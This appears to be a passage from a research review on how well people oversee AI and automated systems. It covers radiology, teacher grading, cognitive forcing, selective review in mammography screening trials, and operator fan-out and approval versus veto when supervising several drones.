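The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. An ideal decision-maker would set b and d to 1 and count only the evidence from the AI that adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent even though both came partly from the same X-ray.

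The second mistake is double counting. Suppose a condition is as likely as not before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a shadow on it makes the radiologist 75 percent sure that the condition is present. The AI also reports 75 percent because of the same shadow. Its answer adds no information, so the radiologist should stay at 75 percent. If they treat it as independent evidence, they multiply odds of 3 to 1 by another 3 and reach 9 to 1, or 90 percent. Even if they give it only half the weight of independent evidence (b = 0.5), they end up at about 84 percent.

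Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight would still move toward the right answer, just not far enough, so this mistake could never make them worse than they were without the AI. But counting the same information twice can push them past the right answer, which is why more information sometimes led to worse decisions.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend dividing cases between the AI and radiologists. For most patients, the best choice was to let one or the other decide alone, depending on how confident the AI was. Giving the case to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction was seldom best. A rule that a radiologist must review every AI reading would therefore impose the arrangement that worked least well in this experiment. If radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly, using both together would be best for many more patients.

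The study is a limited test of such a rule. The radiologists always made the decision, and the experiment varied whether they saw the AI's prediction, not whether they were required to check it. The AI was also an academic system from 2019 that used only the image. If a newer system could also read the patient's history, radiologists would have less information that the AI lacked.

### Teachers who correct a wrong grade

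Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but other professionals have let an AI's mistakes stand more often than a colleague's. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark the exercise deserved. The teachers also saw a list of which of the five answers were right. A label attributed the suggested mark to a colleague for half of the teachers and to an AI system for the other half.

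The suggested mark was always wrong. The student had four answers right and deserved 8 in the harsh version, and had one right and deserved 2 in the lenient version. Goulas and colleagues assigned the labels at random and kept everything else the same, so any difference between the groups must come from what teachers believed about the source.

When the mark was too harsh and seemed to come from a colleague, the teachers' own marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark. When it seemed to come from an AI, they were 1.59 points away, a raw difference of 14 percent. Goulas and colleagues put the effect at 22 percent, using a regression estimate of 0.30 points. When the mark was too lenient, its apparent source made no significant difference.

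Teachers removed about 54 percent of the 3-point error when the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's and 47 percent when it was labelled as the AI's. Both figures are low, given that the teachers had a list of the right and wrong answers. Some teachers may have had reasons to mark the exercise differently, for instance because they thought one answer mattered more than another. That would affect the size of the remaining error but not the difference between the labels.

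Teachers deferred to the AI even though, on average, they rated it less favourably than the colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness. But those who thought the AI was competent and responsible for its marks were more likely to leave a harsh mark nearly unchanged, and these beliefs accounted for more than half of the effect. Younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred most, and they may be the people a school would choose to supervise an AI grader.

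Sele and Chugunova's experiment had similar results. Participants were equally likely to change estimates from a person and from a model, but they changed the model's by less. How often reviewers catch errors therefore depends partly on who they think made them, so a catch rate measured with human mistakes may be too high for a machine's.

In Goulas and colleagues' experiment, every teacher saw one exercise, and every suggested mark was wrong. The experiment therefore measured how well teachers corrected errors, but not how often they would have changed a correct mark to a wrong one. Without that second measurement, a school cannot use the results to determine whether having teachers review an accurate AI grader would raise or lower the accuracy of its grades.

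### Whether the results hold for newer AI

The experiments in the meta-analysis ended in mid-2023, and machines have since overtaken people at many more tasks. Teams in the meta-analysis lost 0.54 when the machine was better and gained 0.46 when the person was, which suggests that losses are more common now. Together with the overall average of −0.23, these effects imply that the machine was better in roughly 70 percent of the comparisons. If that share rose to 90 percent and the two effects stayed the same, the average would fall to −0.44.

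*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Its model assumes that people overlook how much their own information overlaps with the AI's, which is the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues observed in radiologists. An AI above a certain level of ability then does better alone than the person does with or without its help. If the overlap is severe, that level is the person's own ability. If people combined the information perfectly, they would always add something, so there would be no such level.

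Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) partly tested the expectation in *AutoAnalysis* by repeating their earlier analysis for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. AI agents searched for studies, selected them and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new studies. By October 2026, the collection held 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

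| | Experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 | Generative AI, as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons behind the second row | 370 | 171 |

The newer estimate still shows a loss and is larger, but this does not establish that the problem has grown. The two confidence intervals overlap widely (−0.39 to −0.07 for the older estimate, −0.52 to −0.18 for the newer), and excluding eight outlying experiments reduces the newer loss to 0.20. The older results do not show a steady trend either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the original meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023.

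In the newer collection, people gained more from the AI when it was better than they were. This fits the older results, in which teams beat unaided people by the widest margin when the machine was strong, but still did worse than the machine alone. A hospital that only compared its doctors with and without the AI could therefore see the largest improvement in cases where the AI would have done better without the doctors.

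Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when the person and the AI did different parts of a task than when they did not divide the work. The earlier analysis included only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, too few to show whether it helps. The newer result is still only a correlation, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the newer collection (about 12 percent) measured the machine alone, and they may not be typical of the rest. The collection also leaves out work that has not been peer reviewed, and since review takes time, it probably under-represents the newest AI systems. The automated methods used to select papers and extract numbers seem less of a concern. A recheck of 30 papers at each stage, done by an AI model from a different company, matched 90 percent of the first screening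 decisions and 83 percent of the final selections, and found no errors in the extracted numbers.

### Stakes and error rates

Participants in these experiments usually have little to lose. Sele and Chugunova offered at most 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction, and Goulas and colleagues gave 50 cents to charity for each completed survey. People might check more carefully if a mistake could kill a patient or get them fired.

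Evidence from radiology suggests that low stakes do not fully explain the results of these experiments. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the results did not differ significantly between radiologists who could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy and those who could not. The participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. But a bonus cannot reproduce the fear of a lawsuit, which might make a doctor more reluctant to override the AI or to agree with it.

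Experimenters also decide how often the machine is wrong. The AI in the hotel and bird tasks was wrong 27 percent of the time, and the suggested mark in the Greek experiment was wrong every time. Machines in everyday use are often much more reliable, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. People would therefore probably catch a smaller share of a reliable machine's errors than they catch in experiments with frequent errors.

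### Learning over repeated use

Most participants also have no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers in the original meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Without that feedback, reviewers have little basis for judging when the machine is reliable.

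Ten of the 74 studies gave feedback in at least some of their conditions. Compared with the better of person and machine, teams averaged a gain of 0.12 with feedback and a loss of 0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, teams gained 0.30 with feedback and lost 0.31 without it. Explanations may help only when people can find out whether the explanations were good.

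Berger and colleagues find this encouraging, because better-designed experiments might show more synergy. But only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and no study assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Feedback is also scarce in many jobs where people review machines' output; a bank that refuses a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

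Practice can make reviewers worse as well as better. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, examined 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They divide the effect of assistance after a period of use into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

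The immediate effect is the change in performance when a person first receives the machine's help. The habituation effect is the further change from having used it on every earlier case. For example, if a new diagnostic aid first raises a doctor's accuracy by 6 points, but months of use make the doctor trust it so much that accuracy falls by 8 points, the total effect is a loss of 2 points. A one-session trial would measure only the 6-point gain. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the machine's help with people who never had it, to show whether using the machine raised or lowered their own skill.

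Many trials switch the machine's help on and off at random for each case. This is efficient, but habits that people form with the machine carry over to the cases they judge without it, so the comparison can be misleading. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping the help at different times for different people, with some people having it throughout and others never having it. Agarwal and colleagues checked the related problem of whether the order of the conditions affected diagnostic quality, and found that it did not. However, their radiologists made at most 240 assessments each, far fewer than they would in a year of ordinary work.

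*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the suspected clots it flagged at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or started checking it less carefully. The rejection rate alone cannot show which happened, because it includes both false alarms they caught and real clots they dismissed.

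## Trials of different ways to arrange the review

Reviewers usually see the machine's answer together with the case and can change it freely. The losses in experiments could come from that arrangement rather than from review itself, so researchers have tried other arrangements. Some have reviewers judge the case before they see the machine's answer, to raise their catch rate. Others limit the changes reviewers can make, to lower their false override rate. Selective review sends reviewers only the cases in which the machine is less accurate.

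### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that stops people from accepting an answer automatically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. When people review a machine's output, the simplest version makes them commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. This should prevent anchoring, and any disagreement then gives the reviewer a reason to look again.

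Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, reported an early success. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In some rounds people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In others they saw them only after clicking a button, waiting 30 seconds, or choosing an ingredient themselves.

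| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

With forcing, people corrected more than three times as large a share of the AI's errors, but people with no AI still did far better on the same meals. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that forcing made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right, at about 67 percent compared with 72 percent without forcing, which offset most of the gain. With or without forcing, people using the AI did worse than the AI alone. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no evidence that judging first works better than the other two.

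Results with medical decisions have been weaker. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants who least enjoy effortful thinking. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists all judged each case before seeing the AI's advice. The advice raised their accuracy only from 63 to 65 percent, and wrong advice still lowered it by 7 percent.

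In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether judging a case before seeing the machine's answer helps when the machine starts to fail. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants were first told that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, then on six, five and none of the next three sets of ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others classified each recording themselves and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's.

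The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last, although the answers people gave before seeing the AI's answer did not get significantly worse. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so accuracy in that block equals the catch rate. It was 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first and 52 percent for those who judged first. With 24 people in each group, that gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so the trial is better evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

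Review also lowered accuracy while the AI still worked well. In the first block, the AI alone would have scored 90 percent, but the physicians reviewing its answers scored 81. They must have rejected between about 10 percent of its right answers, if they never caught its one error, and about 21 percent, if they always caught it. In the later blocks, when the AI was failing, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians who judged without it.

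Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the machine's answer can tell when they disagree with it, but not which of them is right. For example, a physician might be right 80 percent of the time and believe the AI is right 96 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the physician should think the AI is about 86 percent likely to be right whenever they disagree. Deferring to the AI is reasonable given those beliefs, and the mistake is the outdated 96 percent estimate. The results fit this explanation. Physicians who judged first lost confidence in their own answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability unprompted, and only 18 reported one when Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes.

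The AI's decline was unusually steep, and a slower or less regular malfunction could be harder to notice. All participants went through the four blocks in the same order. In the last block, the sound and its picture also came from different recordings, so the results there may not be due to the AI's errors alone.

A larger trial with a more capable AI also found no advantage in judging first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 doctors work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared their reasoning with its own. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent and those who gave their own first scored 82, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher, a significant difference. Without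 the AI, doctors scored 75 percent, and the AI alone scored about 87.

The AI itself may have anchored on the doctors' answers. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the system had instructions to ignore those answers when forming its own view. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A workflow in which the person judges first should therefore hide the person's answer from the AI.

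Among doctors who followed the instructions, judging first also added about a minute and a half to cases that otherwise took ten and a half minutes. It may still be worth doing for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could preserve diagnostic skill, and the first answers give a hospital a running record of how well its staff do unaided.

### Explanations and confidence scores

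An explanation helps a reviewer if it makes an answer easier to check than to work out. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when they did this. For example, a lawyer can check an AI's answer about a contract in seconds if the AI points to the clause it relied on, but a doctor who is given a list of the symptoms behind an AI's diagnosis still has to make the diagnosis again.

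Many explanations fail this test, which may be why Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found no significant average benefit from them. Miliard describes in *JAMA research* a randomised survey in which hospital clinicians judged cases with the help of deliberately biased AI models. Pictures explaining the models' output did not meaningfully protect the clinicians from the bias. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged tutoring decisions with and without an AI's suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more mistakes than those who did not, whether they saw a label alone, written reasoning or highlighted text. With the label alone, tutors were wrong on 66 percent of these questions and members of the public on about 76 percent.

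People can use a confidence score to decide which answers to check, but it doesn't help them check those answers. The meta-analysis found no significant average benefit from these scores either, and in the meal experiment a message about the AI's uncertainty made no significant difference.

A recent trial had a better result with accuracy ratings that came from outside the AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation and a matching traffic light. Each rating was an average from three AI models of different families. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 percentage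 points higher than those without them (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This score drew on three other models, so it may flag mistakes that ChatGPT would repeat with confidence, which could explain why it helped when other scores had not. But Qazi and colleagues tested the aids together, so the result does not show which of them worked. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, far more than in most real work, and warnings become less informative as errors become rarer.

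Suppose a warning light comes on for 80 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. If half of the answers are wrong, 89 percent of the warnings are justified. If 3 percent of the answers are wrong, only 20 percent of the warnings are justified, and a reviewer may learn to ignore the light.

### Limiting the person's options

In another arrangement, the machine decides which choices the person may make. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this in a game about fighting a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and the fire may then spread from the others.

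An AI gives every burning tile a score for how useful it would be to put that tile out. The system rescales these scores so that the best tile has 1 and the worst 0, and offers the player only the tiles whose score is close enough to the best:

offer a tile if its score + W ≥ 1 − ε

ε (epsilon) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much freedom the player has, and W is a small random boost. The player may choose any burning tile when ε is 1, and nearly always only the tile the AI scores highest when ε is 0. With ε at 0.10 and tiles scoring 1, 0.95, 0.88 and 0, the system always offers the first two, offers the third about 5 percent of the time, when W is at least 0.02, and in practice never offers the fourth.

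The boost makes it easier to find the best ε. A tiny change in ε could otherwise suddenly add or remove a tile, but the boost makes the chance of each set of tiles change gradually. Players' average results then change gradually too, so a result at one value helps estimate the results at nearby values. The search algorithm starts by splitting the range from 0 to 1 in half and trying the midpoint of each half in several games. It drops any interval whose result is too far below the best, splits the remaining ones in half and tries their midpoints in more games. It therefore runs most of its games near the best value.

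Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people, who each played ten games with various values of ε. Players scored higher when fewer tiles caught fire, with later losses counting slightly less. At the best value of ε, players did 29.65 percent better than people who could choose any tile and 2.31 percent better than the AI alone, so the team achieved synergy. The AI alone did much better than unaided people, and teams in the meta-analysis usually lost most in that situation.

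Players did not need to know when to trust the AI. They could not choose the actions it rated worst, but they could use their own judgment among those it rated nearly equal. This prevents the most harmful overrides, but it also prevents useful ones, because a person cannot choose the right action if the AI gives it a low score, even when the mistake is obvious. The arrangement would violate a rule that a person must always be able to override the machine, unless the system also let people choose actions outside the permitted set in an emergency.

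The gain over the AI is small, and it may be overstated because the researchers measured it at the best of many settings. They also tested the system on only one toy game. They report that earlier systems of the same kind achieved synergy in classification tasks, where people chose from a short list of answers. That makes the idea more credible, although the earlier work came from the same research group.

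### Selective review

Selective review uses the machine's confidence or another measure of risk to decide which cases a person sees. By the earlier break-even condition, a person should review a case only if the machine's chance of being right on it is below c / (c + f), which was about 93 percent for the reviewer in the example.

Suppose this reviewer works with the 97 percent machine again, but the machine assigns high confidence to 800 of its 1,000 decisions and low confidence to the other 200.

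| | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 200 |
| Machine's errors | 4 | 26 |
| Machine's accuracy | 99.5% | 87% |
| Errors the reviewer would correct | 2 | 13 |
| Right answers the reviewer would overturn | about 32 | about 7 |
| Effect of review | about −30 | about +6 |

The team ends up with about 946 correct answers if the reviewer checks every case, 970 if the reviewer checks none, and about 976 if the reviewer checks only the unsure cases, which takes a fifth of the work of checking them all. Checking only the unsure cases may also make the reviewer more attentive, since 13 percent of them contain an error, compared with 3 percent of all cases.

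The weak point is that nobody reviews the four errors the machine makes with high confidence. A reviewer would have caught two of them but also made about 32 needless overrides. Full review is therefore better if a missed error does more than about 16 times as much harm as a needless override, leaving aside the reviewer's time. The method also depends on confidence scores that reflect the machine's accuracy. If the scores do not fall when the machine fails, as might happen in a malfunction, the wrong cases will go to the reviewer.

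The largest trial of a related arrangement is the Swedish MASAI trial in breast cancer screening, described in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023). Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In the trial, an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the risk score, and for scores of 8 and above they also saw marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the images without them.

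The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the number of readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

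| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44 percent fewer readings and found more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial's limit was a 20 percent increase, so the result shows that the new arrangement was not worse by more than that, but it does not show that the arrangement prevented interval cancers. Of the 76 additional cancers that screening found, 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some such cancers would never have caused harm, so some of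 the additional findings may not be a benefit.

MASAI shows that a second reader is unnecessary for most women when an AI helps the first. A radiologist still read every examination, so the trial did not test dropping human review. It also does not show how much of the gain came from choosing which examinations got two readers and how much came from the marks and risk scores.

AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish trial with 31,301 women, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot. The AI classed low-risk examinations as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, this strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that it also increased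 the rate of cancer detection.

The Spanish researchers applied ordinary double reading to the same women in parallel, so they could compare the strategies directly on identical examinations and no woman had to depend on the AI alone. The main outcomes were workload, cancers found and women recalled, not interval cancers, so the trial provides less evidence than MASAI about cancers that both strategies missed.

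The choice of threshold determines how much risk an organisation accepts in return for less work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) modelled two ways of letting an AI replace the second reader in some cases. One cut the workload by 44 percent but missed a cancer that routine double reading had found, while the other cut it by 37 percent and missed none. The study also used the AI to select examinations for an additional human reading, which found more cancers but raised the workload by 6 percent.

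### Planted errors and feedback

An organisation can also mix cases with known answers into the reviewer's work. In airport security, for example, software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planted errors might keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, and they let the organisation measure the catch rate. Adding 100 cases with planted errors to 1,000 cases that already contain 30 errors would raise the share of cases with an error from 3 to about 12 percent and increase the workload by a tenth. If the reviewer caught half of the planted errors, the organisation could estimate that the reviewer catches between about 40 and 60 percent of errors of that kind.

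None of the trials above tested whether planted errors improve a reviewer's work. The studies by Schlicker's and Qazi's teams used wrong answers to measure how people handled errors, but neither study compared reviewers who regularly met planted errors with reviewers who did not. Wang and Baiocchi cite evidence that an algorithm's early mistakes can make people rely on it too little later. Planted errors could have the same effect and raise the false override rate, unless reviewers learn immediately which errors were planted.

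Feedback helped Mackworth's radar watchers, but in Caruso and colleagues' pooled results it made people miss more rare targets, perhaps because when targets are rare, feedback after every case mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback might work better combined with planted errors, which would give reviewers more misses to learn from, but that combination needs its own trial.

Cases with known answers can also test the machine directly. An AI that is right 90 percent of the time should classify about 45 of 50 known heart sounds correctly. If its accuracy fell to 60 percent, it would get only about 30 right, and a technician could notice the drop without relying on the doctors. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers with monitoring tools may be better placed to detect malfunctions than physicians treating patients under time pressure.

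### Support from more than one trial

Using an AI to decide how many people read each mammogram has the strongest support. The Swedish and Spanish trials support it, and so does *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Roy, Sossavi and Molière, 2026), which pooled studies of several arrangements and found that this kind of triage consistently halved radiologists' workload without reducing detection. Replacing the second reader with an AI may save less work, because people must then settle disagreements between the AI and the first reader. There is less evidence for leaving some cases to the AI alone. All of these results come from one task, reading mammograms, in which experts can later check most outcomes.

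Limiting the options people can choose from has produced better results than people or machines alone in more than one experiment, but most of this evidence comes from one research group, and none of it from consequential work. Asking people to judge a case before they see the machine's answer has been tested more widely. Early studies found that it improved results when the machine was wrong, but it had no overall benefit in the two randomised trials with doctors. The outside confidence rating improved results in one trial. Part of the loss from review therefore comes from how organisations arrange it. The most successful arrangements limit how many decisions people check or how they can change them.

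## Experiments with one or more operators and many machines

When one person supervises several drones, the others may need help while that person is attending to one of them. By contrast, a radiologist who takes an extra minute over an X-ray delays one result. Time spent reviewing one machine therefore leaves more machines unattended as their number grows, and requiring the operator to approve each action can limit how many machines a team can use.

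### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can supervise at once without loss of performance. Mitchell and colleagues give the usual formula:

FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine works acceptably unattended. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. Suppose a drone can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. While it flies, the operator has time to attend to six other drones, so the fan-out is 60/10 + 1 = 7.

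If the operator must also approve what each drone does next, and checking the proposal takes another 10 seconds, the fan-out falls to 60/20 + 1 = 4. The drones are as capable as before, but a team flying 28 of them now needs seven operators instead of four. Approval can also shorten the neglect time. A drone that needs approval every 30 seconds has a neglect time of at most 30 seconds, however well it flies. With 20-second interactions, its fan-out is then only 2.5. A veto does not shorten the neglect time in this way, because the drone does not stop to wait.

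Even these numbers are too high for practical use, because they are based on an operator who never pauses. According to earlier research cited by Mitchell and colleagues, operators should spend no more than 70 percent of their time on interactions. With that limit, the operator in the example could handle four drones without the extra approval step and two with it.

The formula also assumes that a machine gets help as soon as it needs it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore add the time that machines spend waiting:

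FO = NT / (IT + WT − ΣWTI) + 1

WT is the total waiting time, and ΣWTI is the part during which the operator is already working on the machine's problem. IT includes that part, so the formula subtracts ΣWTI to avoid counting it twice. The denominator is then the sum of the interaction time, the time a machine queues behind others, and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. If the drone in the first example queued for 5 seconds and went unnoticed for 15, the fan-out would fall from 7 to 60/30 + 1 = 3. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that any estimate of an operator's capacity should model these waits, because they could lead to a system failure.

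In an average 30-minute session of the MIT experiment with four simulated drones, the drones waited 82 seconds while the operator worked on their problems, 35 seconds in a queue, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed the problem. Operators who left problems unnoticed for longer had much lower scores (a correlation of −0.89). Part of this correlation comes from the scoring method, since a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds to the waiting time.

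More automation shortened the time operators spent on each problem but had no statistically significant effect on how long problems went unnoticed. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that there will always be a limit to how many vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are. The experiment supports this only indirectly. It never varied the number of drones, and its operators had at most two hours of training.

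Better displays can shorten both the time operators spend on each machine and the time problems go unnoticed. Porat and colleagues asked five experienced military drone operators to monitor the health of five simulated drones, using readings such as those from the engine and communications link. When the operators worked from a paper list of normal values, they took five minutes to check one drone and an average of 13 minutes to trace a fault to its source. The researchers then put all five drones on the screen together and had the computer mark every abnormal value. Operators now checked a drone in two minutes and noticed most faults within about five seconds. They did equally well with ten drones. The same five people tested each version, at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

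With moderate automation, an experienced operator in these studies could supervise up to 15 drones when only monitoring their condition, but no more than three when also managing the missions and cameras. Other estimates also vary with the task. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which US Navy personnel managed up to 12 simulated missiles, which flew themselves and needed a person only to change their targets.

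Alerts are another way to reduce unnoticed waits. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 people each supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors for three ten-minute sessions. One session had no alerts, in another a fixed threshold triggered them, and in the third the robot used a learned rule to decide when to ask for help. This design separates the effect of asking for help from that of the robot's other abilities. It also tests a trade-off, because each alert that shortens one machine's wait may interrupt work on another.

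A high fan-out does not mean that oversight is good. An operator who approved every request within a second without reading it could keep dozens of machines moving but catch none of their errors.

### Approval and veto with several drones

Heath Ruff and colleagues obtained the best-known result in favour of approval before action. One person supervised one, two or four simulated drones looking for targets. The researchers compared manual control, approval and veto, and varied how good the computer's advice was. People performed best and understood the situation best with approval, although they did not always rate their workload as lower. Performance under manual control fell sharply as the number of drones rose.

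Ruff's team did not find the same advantage in its second and third experiments, where approval and veto gave similar results. The second experiment used two or four drones. The third used four and varied how long people had to use their veto. A shorter time limit raised people's workload and lowered their performance. The two arrangements differed little in practice because people with a veto usually acted before the time ran out.

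The results of the MIT experiment favoured giving operators a veto over automated firing. Twelve students and military personnel each supervised four drones in two 30-minute missions with 19 targets. One mission had seven unexpected events, such as a new threat or a cancelled target, and the other had 13, some within a minute of each other. Each operator had one of a text table, a timeline, a timeline with suggestions, or a computer that fired unless they stopped it.

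In the calmer mission, the four groups performed about equally well. In the busier one, the veto group scored significantly higher than the group with suggestions, but not significantly higher than the other two. The veto group's drones also spent the least time waiting. Each operator had about five chances to destroy a cancelled target, and the eight wrong strikes were roughly 13 percent of all such chances. There was no clear difference between the groups in this rate.

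Operators with a veto correctly cancelled the arming or firing of a weapon 13 times. They used the veto button in five of these cases and took the target off the drone's route in the other eight. Their general control over the mission therefore prevented more wrong strikes than the veto button did. Operators who had only the button might have prevented fewer.

The MIT experiment did not test a computer that proposed a strike and waited for consent, so it could not show whether veto is better than approval. Cummings and Mitchell add that Ruff's team did not separate the automation of flying, navigation and weapons.

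The machine's reliability may explain some of the remaining difference. Ruff's team varied the quality of the computer's advice, so people who had to consent to it had mistakes to catch. In the MIT simulation, the computer always followed the rules of engagement, and a strike was wrong only if the orders had changed. If the machine rarely makes a mistake, giving people a veto instead of requiring their consent saves time and lets few additional errors through.

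Time pressure also favoured a veto at MIT. The simulation ran about four times faster than a real mission, and operators who fired by hand had only 30 seconds to arm and fire each weapon. Requiring consent for every shot would probably have made operators miss more targets. However, Ruff's third experiment suggests that time pressure also weakens a veto, because people have less time to decide whether to use it.

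The ranking also depends on the measure, since veto did best on waiting time but showed no clear advantage on wrong strikes. Therefore, neither set of experiments supports a general ranking of approval and veto.

Cummings and Mitchell recommend caution with veto where a wrong action would do serious harm, as with weapons, but think that more automation may suit reconnaissance. Mitchell and colleagues consider the plain timeline the best compromise because it was the only version without a major weakness.

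### Too many decisions

The suggestions at MIT made performance worse by giving operators more to decide. The computer highlighted future periods in which several drones would need attention at once, and recommended moving a target's deadline. The operator then had to ask the higher command for a delay. The chance of getting it depended on how many seconds before the deadline (t) the operator asked:

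P = 1 − e^(−t/450)

A request made one minute ahead had about a 12 percent chance of being granted, and one made 15 minutes ahead had about an 86 percent chance. In the busier mission, operators with suggestions averaged 27 requests, while those with the text table averaged 5. The operators with suggestions often kept asking for the same delay until the last moment while other drones waited. They also tried to improve the whole schedule at once, which was too much work in the time they had.

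Overloaded operators coped in two ways. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling a target for nearly five minutes, and missed six targets. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that temporarily ignoring some drones is the better strategy. An operator who is formally in charge of four machines may therefore be supervising only two of them.

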